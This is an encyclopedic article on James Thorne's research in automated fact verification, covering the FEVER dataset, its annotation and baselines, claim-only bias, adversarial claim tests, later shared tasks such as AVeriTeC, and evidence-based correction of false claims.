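# James Thorne's research on fact verification and the factual reliability of language models

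## James Thorne and the FEVER task: claim, evidence and verdict

James Thorne is a computer scientist who works on automated fact verification, which means using a program to check a written statement against a body of text. He is best known for FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 short statements that he and colleagues at the University of Sheffield and Amazon released in 2018. For each statement, a system must search Wikipedia, pick out the relevant sentences, and decide whether they support the statement, refute it or don't give enough information to do either. Thorne's later research addresses the factual reliability of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can produce fluent statements that have no source.

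Thorne was a doctoral student of Andreas Vlachos from 2016 to 2021. Vlachos's team page lists Amazon as the funder and two Amazon researchers, Christos Christodoulopoulos and Arpit Mittal, as co-supervisors. Thorne began at Sheffield, did part of the FEVER work at Amazon's research office in Cambridge, and submitted his thesis at the University of Cambridge in September 2021. He then ran the XFACT group at the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI at KAIST, a university in South Korea. *Development of techniques for reasoning with knowledge in language models*, an entry in KAIST's 2024 research report, puts the group's work on factual reasoning among the university's top ten achievements of 2023. The group also published on topics other than factuality. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) proposed a way to train language models on human preferences without a separate alignment stage, and Hong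 and Thorne also worked on detecting political bias in news articles. In March 2026, Theia Insights (2026), a Cambridge firm that maps companies' activities for investors, described Thorne as its chief technology officer and a former KAIST professor. Tech.eu's *Theia Insights grabs $8M to map the global economy with AI* names him as one of the firm's founders. He remains active in fact verification as one of ten editors of the *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026).

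### What a system has to do

A claim in FEVER is a sentence that can be checked against a source. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. The Wikipedia page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots gives their other name and places them in Los Angeles County, and the page on Los Angeles County describes it as the country's most populous. Neither sentence is enough alone, so the evidence is the two together, and the verdict is the label they justify, Supported. The other two possible verdicts are Refuted and NotEnoughInfo.

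The task combines retrieval and natural language inference (NLI), two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Retrieval means finding the relevant documents or sentences in a large collection, and NLI means deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. Standard NLI datasets provide both texts, but a FEVER system receives only the claim and has to find the evidence among millions of sentences.

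Finding evidence can be harder than looking up the answer to a question, because a false claim may not contain the words that lead to its refutation. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence that refutes it describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island and does not mention Fiji.

Earlier datasets had left out one half of the task or the other. Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel had collected 106 claims from fact-checking websites in 2014, too few to train a model. William Yang Wang had gathered 12,800 from the site PolitiFact in 2017, but the journalists' justifications were not in a form a program could use, so his systems judged each claim from its wording and from data about the speaker. The Fake News Challenge of the same year supplied the articles along with its 300 claims, so systems did not have to search for evidence. FEVER was meant to follow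 the order professional fact-checkers use, finding evidence first and then deciding.

### Why the verdicts are not "true" and "false"

Supported means that Wikipedia backs the claim, which may still be false. Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the words TRUE and FALSE because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting, and they told annotators that checking Wikipedia's accuracy was not their job. Thorne (2022) adds in a footnote to his doctoral thesis, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, that the aim was to assess a claim against the evidence, not to build a "truth-teller machine". In the 2017 copy of Wikipedia that FEVER uses, one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another 42nd, so a claim about that ranking could be labelled Supported or Refuted depending on which page a system found.

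The third verdict, NotEnoughInfo, is less intuitive. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose it for the claim "Shakira is Canadian," even though Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer and most readers would call the claim false. People can hold two citizenships, so being Colombian does not rule out being Canadian, and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge to decide. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been enough to label the claim Refuted.

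This is a sensible rule and a hard one to apply evenly. Thorne's thesis illustrates Refuted with the claim that Philip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*, against a sentence that names Peter Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer. But films can have two directors, much as people can have two passports. What makes the refutation feel safe is a reader's sense that the sentence would have mentioned a second director, and that is background knowledge too. The thesis describes the standard of proof as roughly what a "reasonable average person" would accept, which is honest about the problem without removing it. (Thorne's later dataset AmbiFC takes up claims on which reasonable people read the evidence differently.)

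### How people wrote and labelled the claims

Fifty annotators, all native speakers of US English, made the dataset in two stages from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. In the first stage, an annotator saw one randomly chosen sentence and used it to write claims, each stating a single fact about the subject of the page. The annotator also saw a small dictionary containing the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. For example, given a sentence about India's land borders and the dictionary entry for China, an annotator could write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country. The dictionary was a compromise between limiting annotators to the source sentence, which would have produced paraphrases that are trivial to check, and letting them use any information, which would have produced claims that Wikipedia could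 not settle.

The same annotator then altered each claim, and these mutations are where most of the false and undecidable claims come from. There were six kinds. The guidelines show them on the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Mutation | Result in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK |
| Substitute something similar | Obama visited France |
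| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU |

In trials, most annotators struggled to negate claims except by adding "not", so the designers made the interface highlight any mutation containing the word to discourage its use. Dissimilar substitutions sometimes produced nonsense, as when one annotator turned a truck into a cat in a claim about articulated trucks. The thesis reports that annotators in the second stage flagged 12.4% of dissimilar substitutions as ambiguous, compared with 1.6% of unaltered claims, and that the dataset excludes the flagged claims.

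In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it had come from. They saw the introductions of the main page and the pages it linked to, and could add any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. If they chose Supported or Refuted, they also marked the sentences that justified the verdict, grouped into minimal sets. Two sentences that were needed together went into one set, and a different sentence that justified the verdict by itself formed another. About 17% of claims needed more than one sentence, and about 12% needed sentences from more than one page, as the Rodney King claim does.

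Annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. This limit matters most for the NotEnoughInfo verdict, which formally means that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. After three minutes, an annotator can report only that they searched and found nothing.

In one of three checks on the result, Thorne and colleagues had five annotators independently label 7,506 of the claims. Their agreement on the verdict, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.6841. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the share of pairs of annotators who agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), the best-known NLI collection of the time, had a reported kappa of 0.7 on an easier task in which annotators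 did not have to find the evidence.

For the second check, expert "super-annotators" searched for every piece of evidence they could find on about 1% of the claims, with no suggested time limit. Measured against their selections, the ordinary annotators had a precision of 95.42% (the experts had also marked nearly everything they marked) and a recall of 72.36% (they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found). Some of the missing evidence hardly matters. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", a super-annotator marked 34 sentences, most of them entries in a list of his films. Only the thesis reports that for about 200 of the 2,079 claims in this check, the ordinary annotators had found evidence that the experts had not. In most of those cases the experts had answered NotEnoughInfo. If experts can overlook evidence in Wikipedia even with no suggested time limit, the verdict NotEnoughInfo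 is less reliable than the other two.

Last, the researchers checked 227 finished examples themselves and judged 91.2% of them correct. Four had the wrong label. The other faults were badly written claims and insufficient evidence for the verdict.

### The baseline, and where it broke

To show how hard the task was, Thorne and colleagues built a simple system from parts that already existed. It works in three steps.

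First it retrieves five Wikipedia pages by comparing the claim's words and two-word phrases with those of every page. The comparison uses a weighting called TF-IDF, which gives a term more weight if it is frequent on the page and rare elsewhere. In the version given in the thesis, a term that occurs f times on a page, and on n of the N pages in the collection, gets the weight log(f + 1) × log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). The name "Kauai" therefore has a large effect on which pages are retrieved, and the word "largest" has very little.

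Next it ranks the sentences on those five pages by the same kind of word overlap and keeps the best five. Finally it joins them into one passage and passes the claim and the passage to an NLI model called decomposable attention, which matches up words in the two texts and outputs one of the three verdicts.

Claims labelled NotEnoughInfo come with no evidence, so the researchers needed substitute text to pair with them when training the NLI model. They tried sentences picked at random from all of Wikipedia and sentences from the page that the retrieval step ranked nearest to the claim. On development data, with the annotators' own evidence supplied for the other claims, the model trained on random sentences was more accurate, at 88.00% against 80.82%. In the full system, with correct evidence required, it scored only 23.53%, against 32.57% for the model trained on sentences from the nearest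 page. Because random sentences are unrelated to the claim, the first model had learned to answer NotEnoughInfo only when the text was off the subject. Real retrieval returns text that is on the subject but doesn't settle the claim, and the model classified that text as supporting or refuting it.

On the test set, the better version gave the right verdict for 50.91% of claims. This fell to 31.87% when Thorne and colleagues also required correct evidence for Supported and Refuted verdicts.

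Retrieval caused most of the system's errors. On the development data, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for only 55.30% of the claims that needed evidence, and the share fell to 44.22% when the text was cut to five sentences. Even with a perfect NLI model, the system would have scored at most 62.81%. The researchers also examined 961 of the system's failures by hand. In 560 of them, retrieval had found no correct evidence, and in 133, correct evidence was found but the NLI model misjudged the claim. In 274 cases, the verdict was correct but the evidence was insufficient.

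In 210 of the 961 cases, the system found evidence that the annotators had not recorded, so some of the counted failures were due to incomplete annotations.

### The FEVER score

The stricter of the two measures became known as the FEVER score. It is the share of claims for which a system gives the right verdict and, where that verdict is Supported or Refuted, also returns at least one complete set of evidence. Extra sentences don't lower the score, but only five sentences count, so returning large parts of Wikipedia doesn't help. Six invented claims about an invented bridge show how the score works. The letters stand for sentences in the source.

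| Claim | Correct answer | System's answer | Verdict right? | FEVER point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Arden Bridge opened in 1931. | Supported by A | Supported; A and four irrelevant sentences | Yes | 1 |
| The Arden Bridge stands in Norland's largest city. | Supported by B and C together | Supported; B only | Yes | 0 |
| The Arden Bridge is made of wood. | Refuted by D, or by E | Refuted; E | Yes | 1 |
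| The Arden Bridge has never closed. | Refuted by F | NotEnoughInfo | No | 0 |
| The Arden Bridge's architect disliked trains. | NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo | Yes | 1 |
| The Arden Bridge inspired a novel. | NotEnoughInfo | Supported; G | No | 0 |

The system gets four of six verdicts right, for an accuracy of 67%, and its FEVER score is 50%. The second row is like the Rodney King example, where finding only half the evidence gets no credit toward the FEVER score.

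A system that answers NotEnoughInfo to every claim gets the last two points and scores 33.33% without finding any evidence. It would get the same score on the real test sets, because the three verdicts are equally common in them and NotEnoughInfo needs no evidence. The baseline scored lower, at 31.87%, but was more useful because it found evidence for some claims. A FEVER score in the low thirties therefore doesn't show that a system can check claims, and it means little unless one also knows how much of the evidence the system found.

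### The 2018 shared task

In July 2018 the organisers opened a competition on 19,998 claims whose verdicts they had withheld. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report entries from 23 teams in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. The baseline scored 27.45% on this blind test set, lower than its score on the original test set. Nineteen teams beat the baseline, but only 15 beat the 33.33% that a system would score by answering NotEnoughInfo for every claim.

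| System | Evidence precision (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Verdict accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Athene UKP TU Darmstadt | 23.61 | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |
| Baseline | 11.28 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |

The leading teams kept the baseline's three steps but mostly replaced the methods used in them. Many extracted names and noun phrases from the claim and looked for Wikipedia pages with matching titles, rather than comparing whole pages by word overlap. The winners, UNC-NLP, matched keywords to titles and ranked the candidates using page-view statistics. They also trained a neural network to choose the sentences and passed its scores to the NLI model to help it weight them.

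Evidence improved more than verdicts did. The baseline's FEVER score was 21 points below its verdict accuracy because many of its correct verdicts came without the right sentences. For UNC-NLP, the gap was four points. The table also shows the effect of not penalizing surplus sentences. Nearly every sentence Papelo returned was good evidence, but it still finished behind two teams for which more than three quarters of the returned sentences were not in the answer key.

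Scores kept rising as the components improved. In his thesis, Thorne rebuilt the pipeline with newer retrieval methods and NLI models and reached a FEVER score of 69%. He and others went on to use adversarial claims and further shared tasks to test whether such a system could handle claims written to make it fail.

The competition also helped the organisers look for gaps in their annotations, since the 23 teams had together searched Wikipedia far more thoroughly than any annotator could in three minutes. Volunteers from the teams and three of the organisers read evidence that the systems had returned but the annotators had not marked. By the time of the report, they had covered 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of evidence for claims already labelled Supported or Refuted, and three claims where one of those two labels was wrong. They also found enough evidence in Wikipedia to settle 87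 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo, 44 as Supported and 43 as Refuted.

The 87 mislabelled claims make up 14% of the 618 sampled, but the error rate across FEVER should be lower because of how the organisers chose the sample. They drew only from claims that at least one system had got wrong, and were more likely to pick a claim the more systems had failed on it. Good systems tend to "fail" together on claims with faulty labels, so the sample contained a disproportionate number of them. Still, 87 errors among the 6,666 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo in the blind test set mean that at least 1.3% of those labels were wrong. Nearly all the verdict errors the volunteers found were of this kind, where an annotator had looked for evidence and missed it.

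## Whether a high score means a system can check facts

A system can score well on FEVER without being able to check facts. It may judge claims by the evidence, as the designers intended, or it may have picked up on how annotators tended to word false claims. Even a system that does use the evidence may work only on claims written from Wikipedia pages, which are rarely the ones people share. The score alone doesn't show which of these is true, so Thorne and other researchers built tests to try to find out.

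### Guessing the verdict from the claim

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It gave the right verdict for 61.7% of the development claims, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The classifier of UNC-NLP, the 2018 winner, scored only about eight points higher with the evidence. This is an example of claim-only bias, in which wording patterns in a dataset let a system guess the verdict without reading any evidence.

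To find the patterns, Schuster and colleagues ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information, p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l)), where p(w, l) is how often phrase w occurs together with verdict l, p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have that verdict, and p(l) is the verdict's share overall. A phrase ranks high for a verdict if it is common and occurs disproportionately with that verdict. The top phrase for Refuted was "did not", with 83% of its occurrences in refuted claims. The share was 88% for "failed to" and 90% for "yet to". FEVER's interface had discouraged annotators from negating claims with "not", and many seem to have used phrases like "failed to" and "yet to" instead.

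Some of BERT's 61.7% could come from knowledge rather than wording, since its training data included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested this on an older model, InferSent. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. World knowledge therefore seems to add about three points for InferSent, but the experiment doesn't show how much it adds for BERT or the much larger models that followed.

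A system that relies on a claim's wording can't account for changes in the facts. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was correct until July 2019, when she won one. A system that relies on the words "failed to" will give the same verdict before and after her win.

To measure how much models depended on the evidence, the researchers wrote a contrary version of both the claim and the evidence for 239 FEVER examples, then crossed them:

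| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim in this "symmetric" set of 956 pairs appears equally often with each verdict, so a claim's wording doesn't help predict the verdict, and guessing gets 50%. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary Supported and Refuted claims to 58.3% on this set, and that of UNC-NLP's classifier fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Half of the evidence in the set is fictional, so a model may also fail because it relies on something it has already learned, such as that Roth is English. But the task is to judge a claim by the evidence supplied, and these models did that at a rate not far above chance.

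### Retraining a model without making it forget

To address this, Schuster and colleagues gave more weight in training to claims where a giveaway phrase appears with an unexpected verdict. This raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set by 3.3 points but lowered it on ordinary claims by 1.6 points.

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, instead took models already trained on FEVER and trained them further on about 700 symmetric pairs. This risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which further training moves the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, away from the values that worked for the original task. The symmetric pairs include no NotEnoughInfo claims, so a model trained on them becomes less likely to give that verdict.

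Elastic weight consolidation, a method that James Kirkpatrick and others had published in 2017, limits the damage by charging for each change. The model minimises

L(θ) = L_FT(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_FT is the error on the new data, θᵢ* is a parameter's value after the original training, θᵢ is its value now, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the model's FEVER predictions are to that parameter. A parameter that hardly affects those predictions can move freely, while an important one behaves as if a stiff spring held it in place. Setting every Fᵢ to 1 makes all the springs equally stiff, which is an older method called L2 regularisation.

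The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same type.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.88 | 74.77 | 88.12 | 78.34 |
| FEVER and symmetric pairs mixed | 86.87 | 79.24 | 88.11 | 87.03 |
| Further training, no penalty | 78.82 | 87.07 | 82.51 | 91.01 |
| Further training, L2 | 79.90 | 86.66 | 83.14 | 90.98 |
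| Further training, elastic weight consolidation | 82.23 | 85.11 | 85.12 | 89.63 |

Thorne and Vlachos used a larger symmetric set of 1,420 pairs, so the 74.77% is not comparable with the 58.3% above. With elastic weight consolidation, BERT kept about ten of the twelve points it had gained on the symmetric pairs, and its drop on FEVER shrank from eight points to under five. Both models retained more with elastic weight consolidation than with L2.

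Simply mixing the 700 pairs into FEVER's training data (second row) gained RoBERTa almost nine points without lowering its ordinary FEVER score. Elastic weight consolidation gained it eleven points but lowered the ordinary score by three. Which method is better depends on how much one values the ordinary score, part of which came from the bias.

Other methods produce similar gains. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained BERT alongside a model that was given only the claims, and multiplied the two models' probabilities. This raised accuracy on the symmetric set by 9.8 points. Thorne and Vlachos found that their own method could be combined with this one. But none of these techniques removes the bias from FEVER's test claims, and *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) advises people who build fact-checking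 applications not to test them on FEVER alone.

### Claims written to make systems fail

A system that reads the evidence can also fail when a claim is phrased in an unfamiliar way. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) tested the four best systems from the 2018 competition and two baselines on rewritten FEVER claims. One type of attack rewrote claims using hand-written rules for common sentence patterns. Another paraphrased them automatically with synonyms and machine translation. The third used rules that a program had learned by looking for paraphrases that changed a model's answer.

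Automatic rewriting often breaks a claim. If the new sentence means something different, the recorded verdict may no longer hold, and a system that answers correctly will count as having failed. A careless attack would then look like a strong one. Thorne and colleagues therefore inspected about 100 claims from each attack and estimated its correctness rate c, the share of claims that were grammatical, rightly labelled and within FEVER's guidelines. They built this rate into two measures, where f(s, a) is the FEVER score of system s on attack a, as a fraction:

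Potency(a) = c_a × the average over all systems of (1 − f(s, a))

Resilience(s) = Σₐ c_a f(s, a) / Σₐ c_a

The paraphrasing attack had the highest average failure rate, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were correct, so its potency was 0.34 × 65.64 = 22.32%. The hand-written rules had a failure rate of 63.16% and were correct 89.5% of the time, for a potency of 56.53%. Unaltered test claims had a potency of 43.46%, higher than the paraphrasing attack's. Resilience also weights each attack by its correctness rate. If a system scores 40% on an attack with a correctness rate of 0.9 and 70% on one with a rate of 0.3, its resilience is (0.9 × 40 + 0.3 × 70) / 1.2 = 47.5%, while a plain average would give 55%.

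Multiplying by c is a rough correction. 66% of the paraphrased claims were faulty and 65.64% of answers were marked as failures, so the systems could in principle have handled every valid claim correctly. Scoring only the valid claims would be cleaner, but someone would have to check every claim to find them. The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* still lists both measures.

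The four leading systems stayed ahead of the baselines, but Papelo rose from fourth in 2018 to first, with a resilience of 58.66% compared with 51.09% for UNC-NLP. Some of Papelo's resilience came from the scoring, which requires no evidence for the label NotEnoughInfo. On claims made with the hand-written rules, the share of the evidence Papelo found dropped from 71% to 50%, and it mostly fell back on that label.

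The rules hurt the NLI step more than the retrieval step. Even when the researchers supplied the correct evidence, the original baseline's NLI model dropped from 82.38% to 62.56%. Most systems also lost more on rewrites that negated a claim than on those that kept its meaning, possibly because they relied on words shared by the claim and the evidence.

Later that year the organisers turned the exercise into a competition, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. "Builders" entered systems, "breakers" wrote up to 1,000 claims each to make those systems fail, and "fixers" tried to correct the weaknesses the claims exposed. Eight systems took part, five of them from 2018.

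| System | FEVER score (%) | Resilience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN (new) | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| CUNLP (new) | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| UNC-NLP | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 62.52 | 35.83 |
| Papelo | 57.36 | 37.31 |
| Baseline | 27.45 | 11.06 |

Breakers had to supply equal numbers of examples for each of the three verdicts, so a system that always answered NotEnoughInfo would have had a resilience score of about 33%. Five of the eight systems scored lower.

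TMLab made the most potent attack, at 66.83%. A language model generated most of the team's claims, and people added the labels and evidence. All three qualifying teams beat the organisers' rule-based attack, which scored 49.68%. Every system had a FEVER score of zero on two types of attack. One type required chains of comparison between the sizes of places (38 valid claims). The other restated Wikipedia sentences in words borrowed from elsewhere (nine valid claims), and there the systems gave the right verdict 43% of the time but never found the right evidence.

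Only CUNLP entered the fixing round. It improved how its system combined pages and reasoned about dates, and the system's resilience rose from 32.92% to 36.61%. The team had designed its attacks around those two weaknesses, so it's hard to tell how much the repair would help against attacks nobody had anticipated.

### When nothing contradicts a false claim

All of these tests use FEVER's method of creating false claims, which is to alter something that Wikipedia covers, so evidence refuting the claims usually exists. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that most real misinformation lacks such evidence.

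Glockner and colleagues' main example is a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers examined it, no reliable source would have had a reason to write that vaccine production will not kill sharks. The fact-checkers instead traced the claim to the assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil harvested from sharks, and showed that this assumption was false. This required what the paper calls a source guarantee, meaning assurance that a document is, or refers to, the claimant's actual reason for making the claim. A page about squalene doesn't contradict the claim until someone establishes that the claim relies on squalene being in the vaccines.

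To see how common this is, they studied 100 false claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that turned on images, scams or impostor messages. Fact-checkers had refuted the other 75 as follows:

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Disproved the claimant's reasoning or source | 35 |
| Showed that the source was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
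| Found evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 |
| Reported that no trustworthy evidence supports it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 |

A system built like those for FEVER can refute only the 20 claims in the third row. It can't refute the 49 in the first two rows, because a claim's wording won't lead it to the relevant document unless it already knows where the claim came from. The sample is small and comes from two American sites, and the paper acknowledges that choosing a single strategy per claim was sometimes a judgement call. But even if a fair number of claims were relabelled, the first two rows would still contain more claims than the third. FEVER's rules would label the shark claim NotEnoughInfo, which is defensible but not much help to someone deciding whether to get vaccinated.

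Datasets of real claims had a different problem, because their builders often searched the web for evidence and collected the fact-checkers' own articles, or pages repeating them, which gave away the verdict. Glockner and colleagues found such leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, a large collection. A BERT model trained on MultiFC's PolitiFact claims got about 59% of verdicts right where evidence had leaked and 26% where the researchers had detected no leak. None of the ten datasets of real misinformation they surveyed had evidence that was both free of leaks and sufficient to justify the verdict.

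### From Wikipedia to fact-checkers' claims

The FEVER organisers had already begun to make the task harder. FEVEROUS, which Rami Aly, Thorne and others released in 2021, requires systems to combine Wikipedia's text with its tables, and the winner of its shared task scored 27%. In 2023 Thorne also co-authored FactKG, which has 108,000 claims to check against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Both datasets make evidence harder to find and combine, but people wrote the claims specifically for them, so neither answers Glockner and colleagues' objection.

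*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Thorne co-wrote, describes 5,783 real claims gathered from fact-checking articles. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions and answers drawn from web pages that predated the claim. A different annotator then had to reach the same verdict from those answers alone, and the organisers discarded the claim if two rounds of this failed. Each claim comes with details such as its speaker and date, which give a system some of the context that a fact-checker would use. One of the four possible verdicts covers conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

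Twenty-one teams entered in 2024. The winner, TUDA_MAI, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored 63%, against 11% for the baseline. Entrants could search a "knowledge store" of web pages that the organisers had collected for each claim, but for some claims the store contained fact-checkers' articles about them. The organisers released a cleaned version. The leak probably didn't decide the result, since TUDA_MAI scored 61% on the thousand older test claims and 64% on the newer ones, which seem to be the ones affected.

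The measure of evidence was a bigger weakness. It compared the wording of a system's answers with the wording of the annotators' answers, and it had almost no correlation (0.005) with people's ratings of how well the evidence covered the reference. One answer gave figures that contradicted the reference but still scored highly because the phrasing was similar.

In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) replaced this measure with a language model that splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and counts how many the system's evidence supports. The correlation with people's ratings rose to about 0.4. The organisers also limited entrants to openly available models running on one graphics processor, with a minute per claim. CTU AIC won with a score of 33.17%, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. The score fell to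 26.90% when the organisers replaced Qwen3-14B with GPT-4o, though they hadn't tuned the system for GPT-4o.

The 2026 task paired text with images. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that HUMANE won with 54.55%, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system built on the newer Gemini 3 Pro reached 53.69%, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 34.66%, so the scores depended on more than the choice of model. Thorne is not an author of the 2025 or 2026 report, but the ACL Anthology's author page, *James Thorne*, lists him as an editor of both years' workshop proceedings.

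| Task | Claims | Condition on evidence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, 2018 | Written from Wikipedia | One complete set of sentences | 64% |
| FEVEROUS, 2021 | Written from Wikipedia text and tables | One complete set of sentences and table cells | 27% |
| AVeriTeC, 2024 | From fact-checkers | Similar wording to the annotators' evidence | 63% |
| AVeriTeC, 2025 | From fact-checkers | More than half of the annotators' facts, judged by a language model | 33% |
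| AVerImaTeC, 2026 | From fact-checkers, with images | More than 0.3 of the annotators' evidence, judged by a language model | 55% |

The conditions differ, so the last column doesn't show progress or decline. It also doesn't show the limits of current language models, because stronger models than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro have since come out. FEVER is now a poor test of such models because they have been trained on Wikipedia, so a high score wouldn't show whether they had used the evidence.

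Real claims also bring back a version of claim-only bias. Fact-checkers mostly choose false claims, so a system that always answered Refuted would be right on 78.1% of the 2026 test claims. The score then depends mainly on the evidence condition. In 2026 the automatic judge's ratings of evidence had a correlation of about 0.3 with people's ratings, lower than in 2025, and the correlation for HUMANE's evidence was 0.06. Systems also rarely earn points on claims where the correct verdict is that there isn't enough evidence. TUDA_MAI earned points on 12% of these claims in 2024, CTU AIC on 10% in 2025 and HUMANE on none in 2026.

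The knowledge stores only partly remove the circularity that Glockner and colleagues describe. The organisers built them with search queries based on the annotators' questions and answers, and the annotators could use the fact-checkers' finished articles. Akhtar and colleagues report the effect on 20 claims. Searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for six, and adding questions written by a model raised that to nine. With the annotators' questions the number was 16, and with the full procedure used to build the store it was 19. In 2024, three teams used a search engine instead of the store, as anyone checking a new claim would have to, and the best of them, Papelo, scored 48%.

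## Claims that need correcting and claims on which the evidence conflicts

If a system correctly labels "LinkedIn is based in Spain" Refuted, the reader learns that the claim is wrong but not where the company is based. Careful readers also sometimes disagree about what the same evidence shows, so a claim may not have one right verdict. Thorne worked on both problems, building systems that rewrite false claims and helping make a dataset that records how annotators disagreed.

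### Rewriting a claim from the evidence

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, define a task in which a system edits a claim so that the evidence supports it. The edited claim must be readable, follow from the evidence and correct the original error. For example, "France is in South America" should become "France is in Europe". Changing it to "France is a republic" would produce a true sentence but would not correct the location.

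False claims paired with their corrections would be the obvious training data for such a system, but no large collection of these pairs existed. Thorne and Vlachos instead hid some of the words in a claim, gave the language model T5 the remaining words and passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and trained it to restore the original claim. The passages often contain the missing words, so the model learns to fill the gaps from them. If the claim is false, filling the gaps this way should produce a different sentence that the evidence supports.

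For the false claim "One Dance was by a Mexican", retrieval might find a sentence describing "One Dance" as a song by Drake, a Canadian rapper. A component called the masker then removes the words most likely to be wrong. The simplest masker removes every word that doesn't appear in the evidence, which leaves "One Dance ___ by a ___". The corrector fills the gaps to give "One Dance was by a Canadian".

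The method depends heavily on retrieval. In *Mask-to-Correct+*, Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran this claim through five search methods, and one returned a passage about the Mexican Hat Dance. The simple masker would leave "Mexican" in place if given that passage as evidence, because the passage contains the word.

Thorne and Vlachos tested the approach on about 65,000 FEVER claims. The reference correction for each claim was the sentence the annotator had written before altering it. Four colleagues who were not authors rated 200 outputs from each system. The table gives the percentage of each system's rated outputs that met each requirement.

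| System | Evidence | Readable | Supported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on example corrections | Chosen by annotators | 98.9 | 88.9 | 68.9 |
| T5 trained on example corrections | Retrieved | 97.7 | 64.7 | 48.9 |
| Masking by word comparison | Retrieved | 89.3 | 57.9 | 40.0 |
| Masking with a verdict classifier | Retrieved | 93.1 | 42.2 | 24.0 |
| Earlier system by Darsh Shah and others | Chosen by annotators | 32.2 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

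The paper's headline result is that its system accurately corrected five times as many claims as the earlier system, 24% compared with 5%. Its table shows a better result for masking by word comparison, which led to accurate corrections for 40% of claims, eight times as many as the earlier system. The more elaborate masker used a trained classifier to find the words that most affected the verdict, and it often removed too much. With both maskers, the corrector had learned from claims with randomly chosen words hidden, which worked better than training it on the output of the masker it was paired with.

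Most of the failures began with the masker or with retrieval. In "Ghost, the film was released in 1994", the masker hid nearly everything except the wrong year, so the corrector couldn't fix it. In a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign, it hid so much that the corrector wrote about her date of birth instead. "Poldark aired on HBO" became "Poldark premiered on TV" because the retrieved evidence didn't name the right channel.

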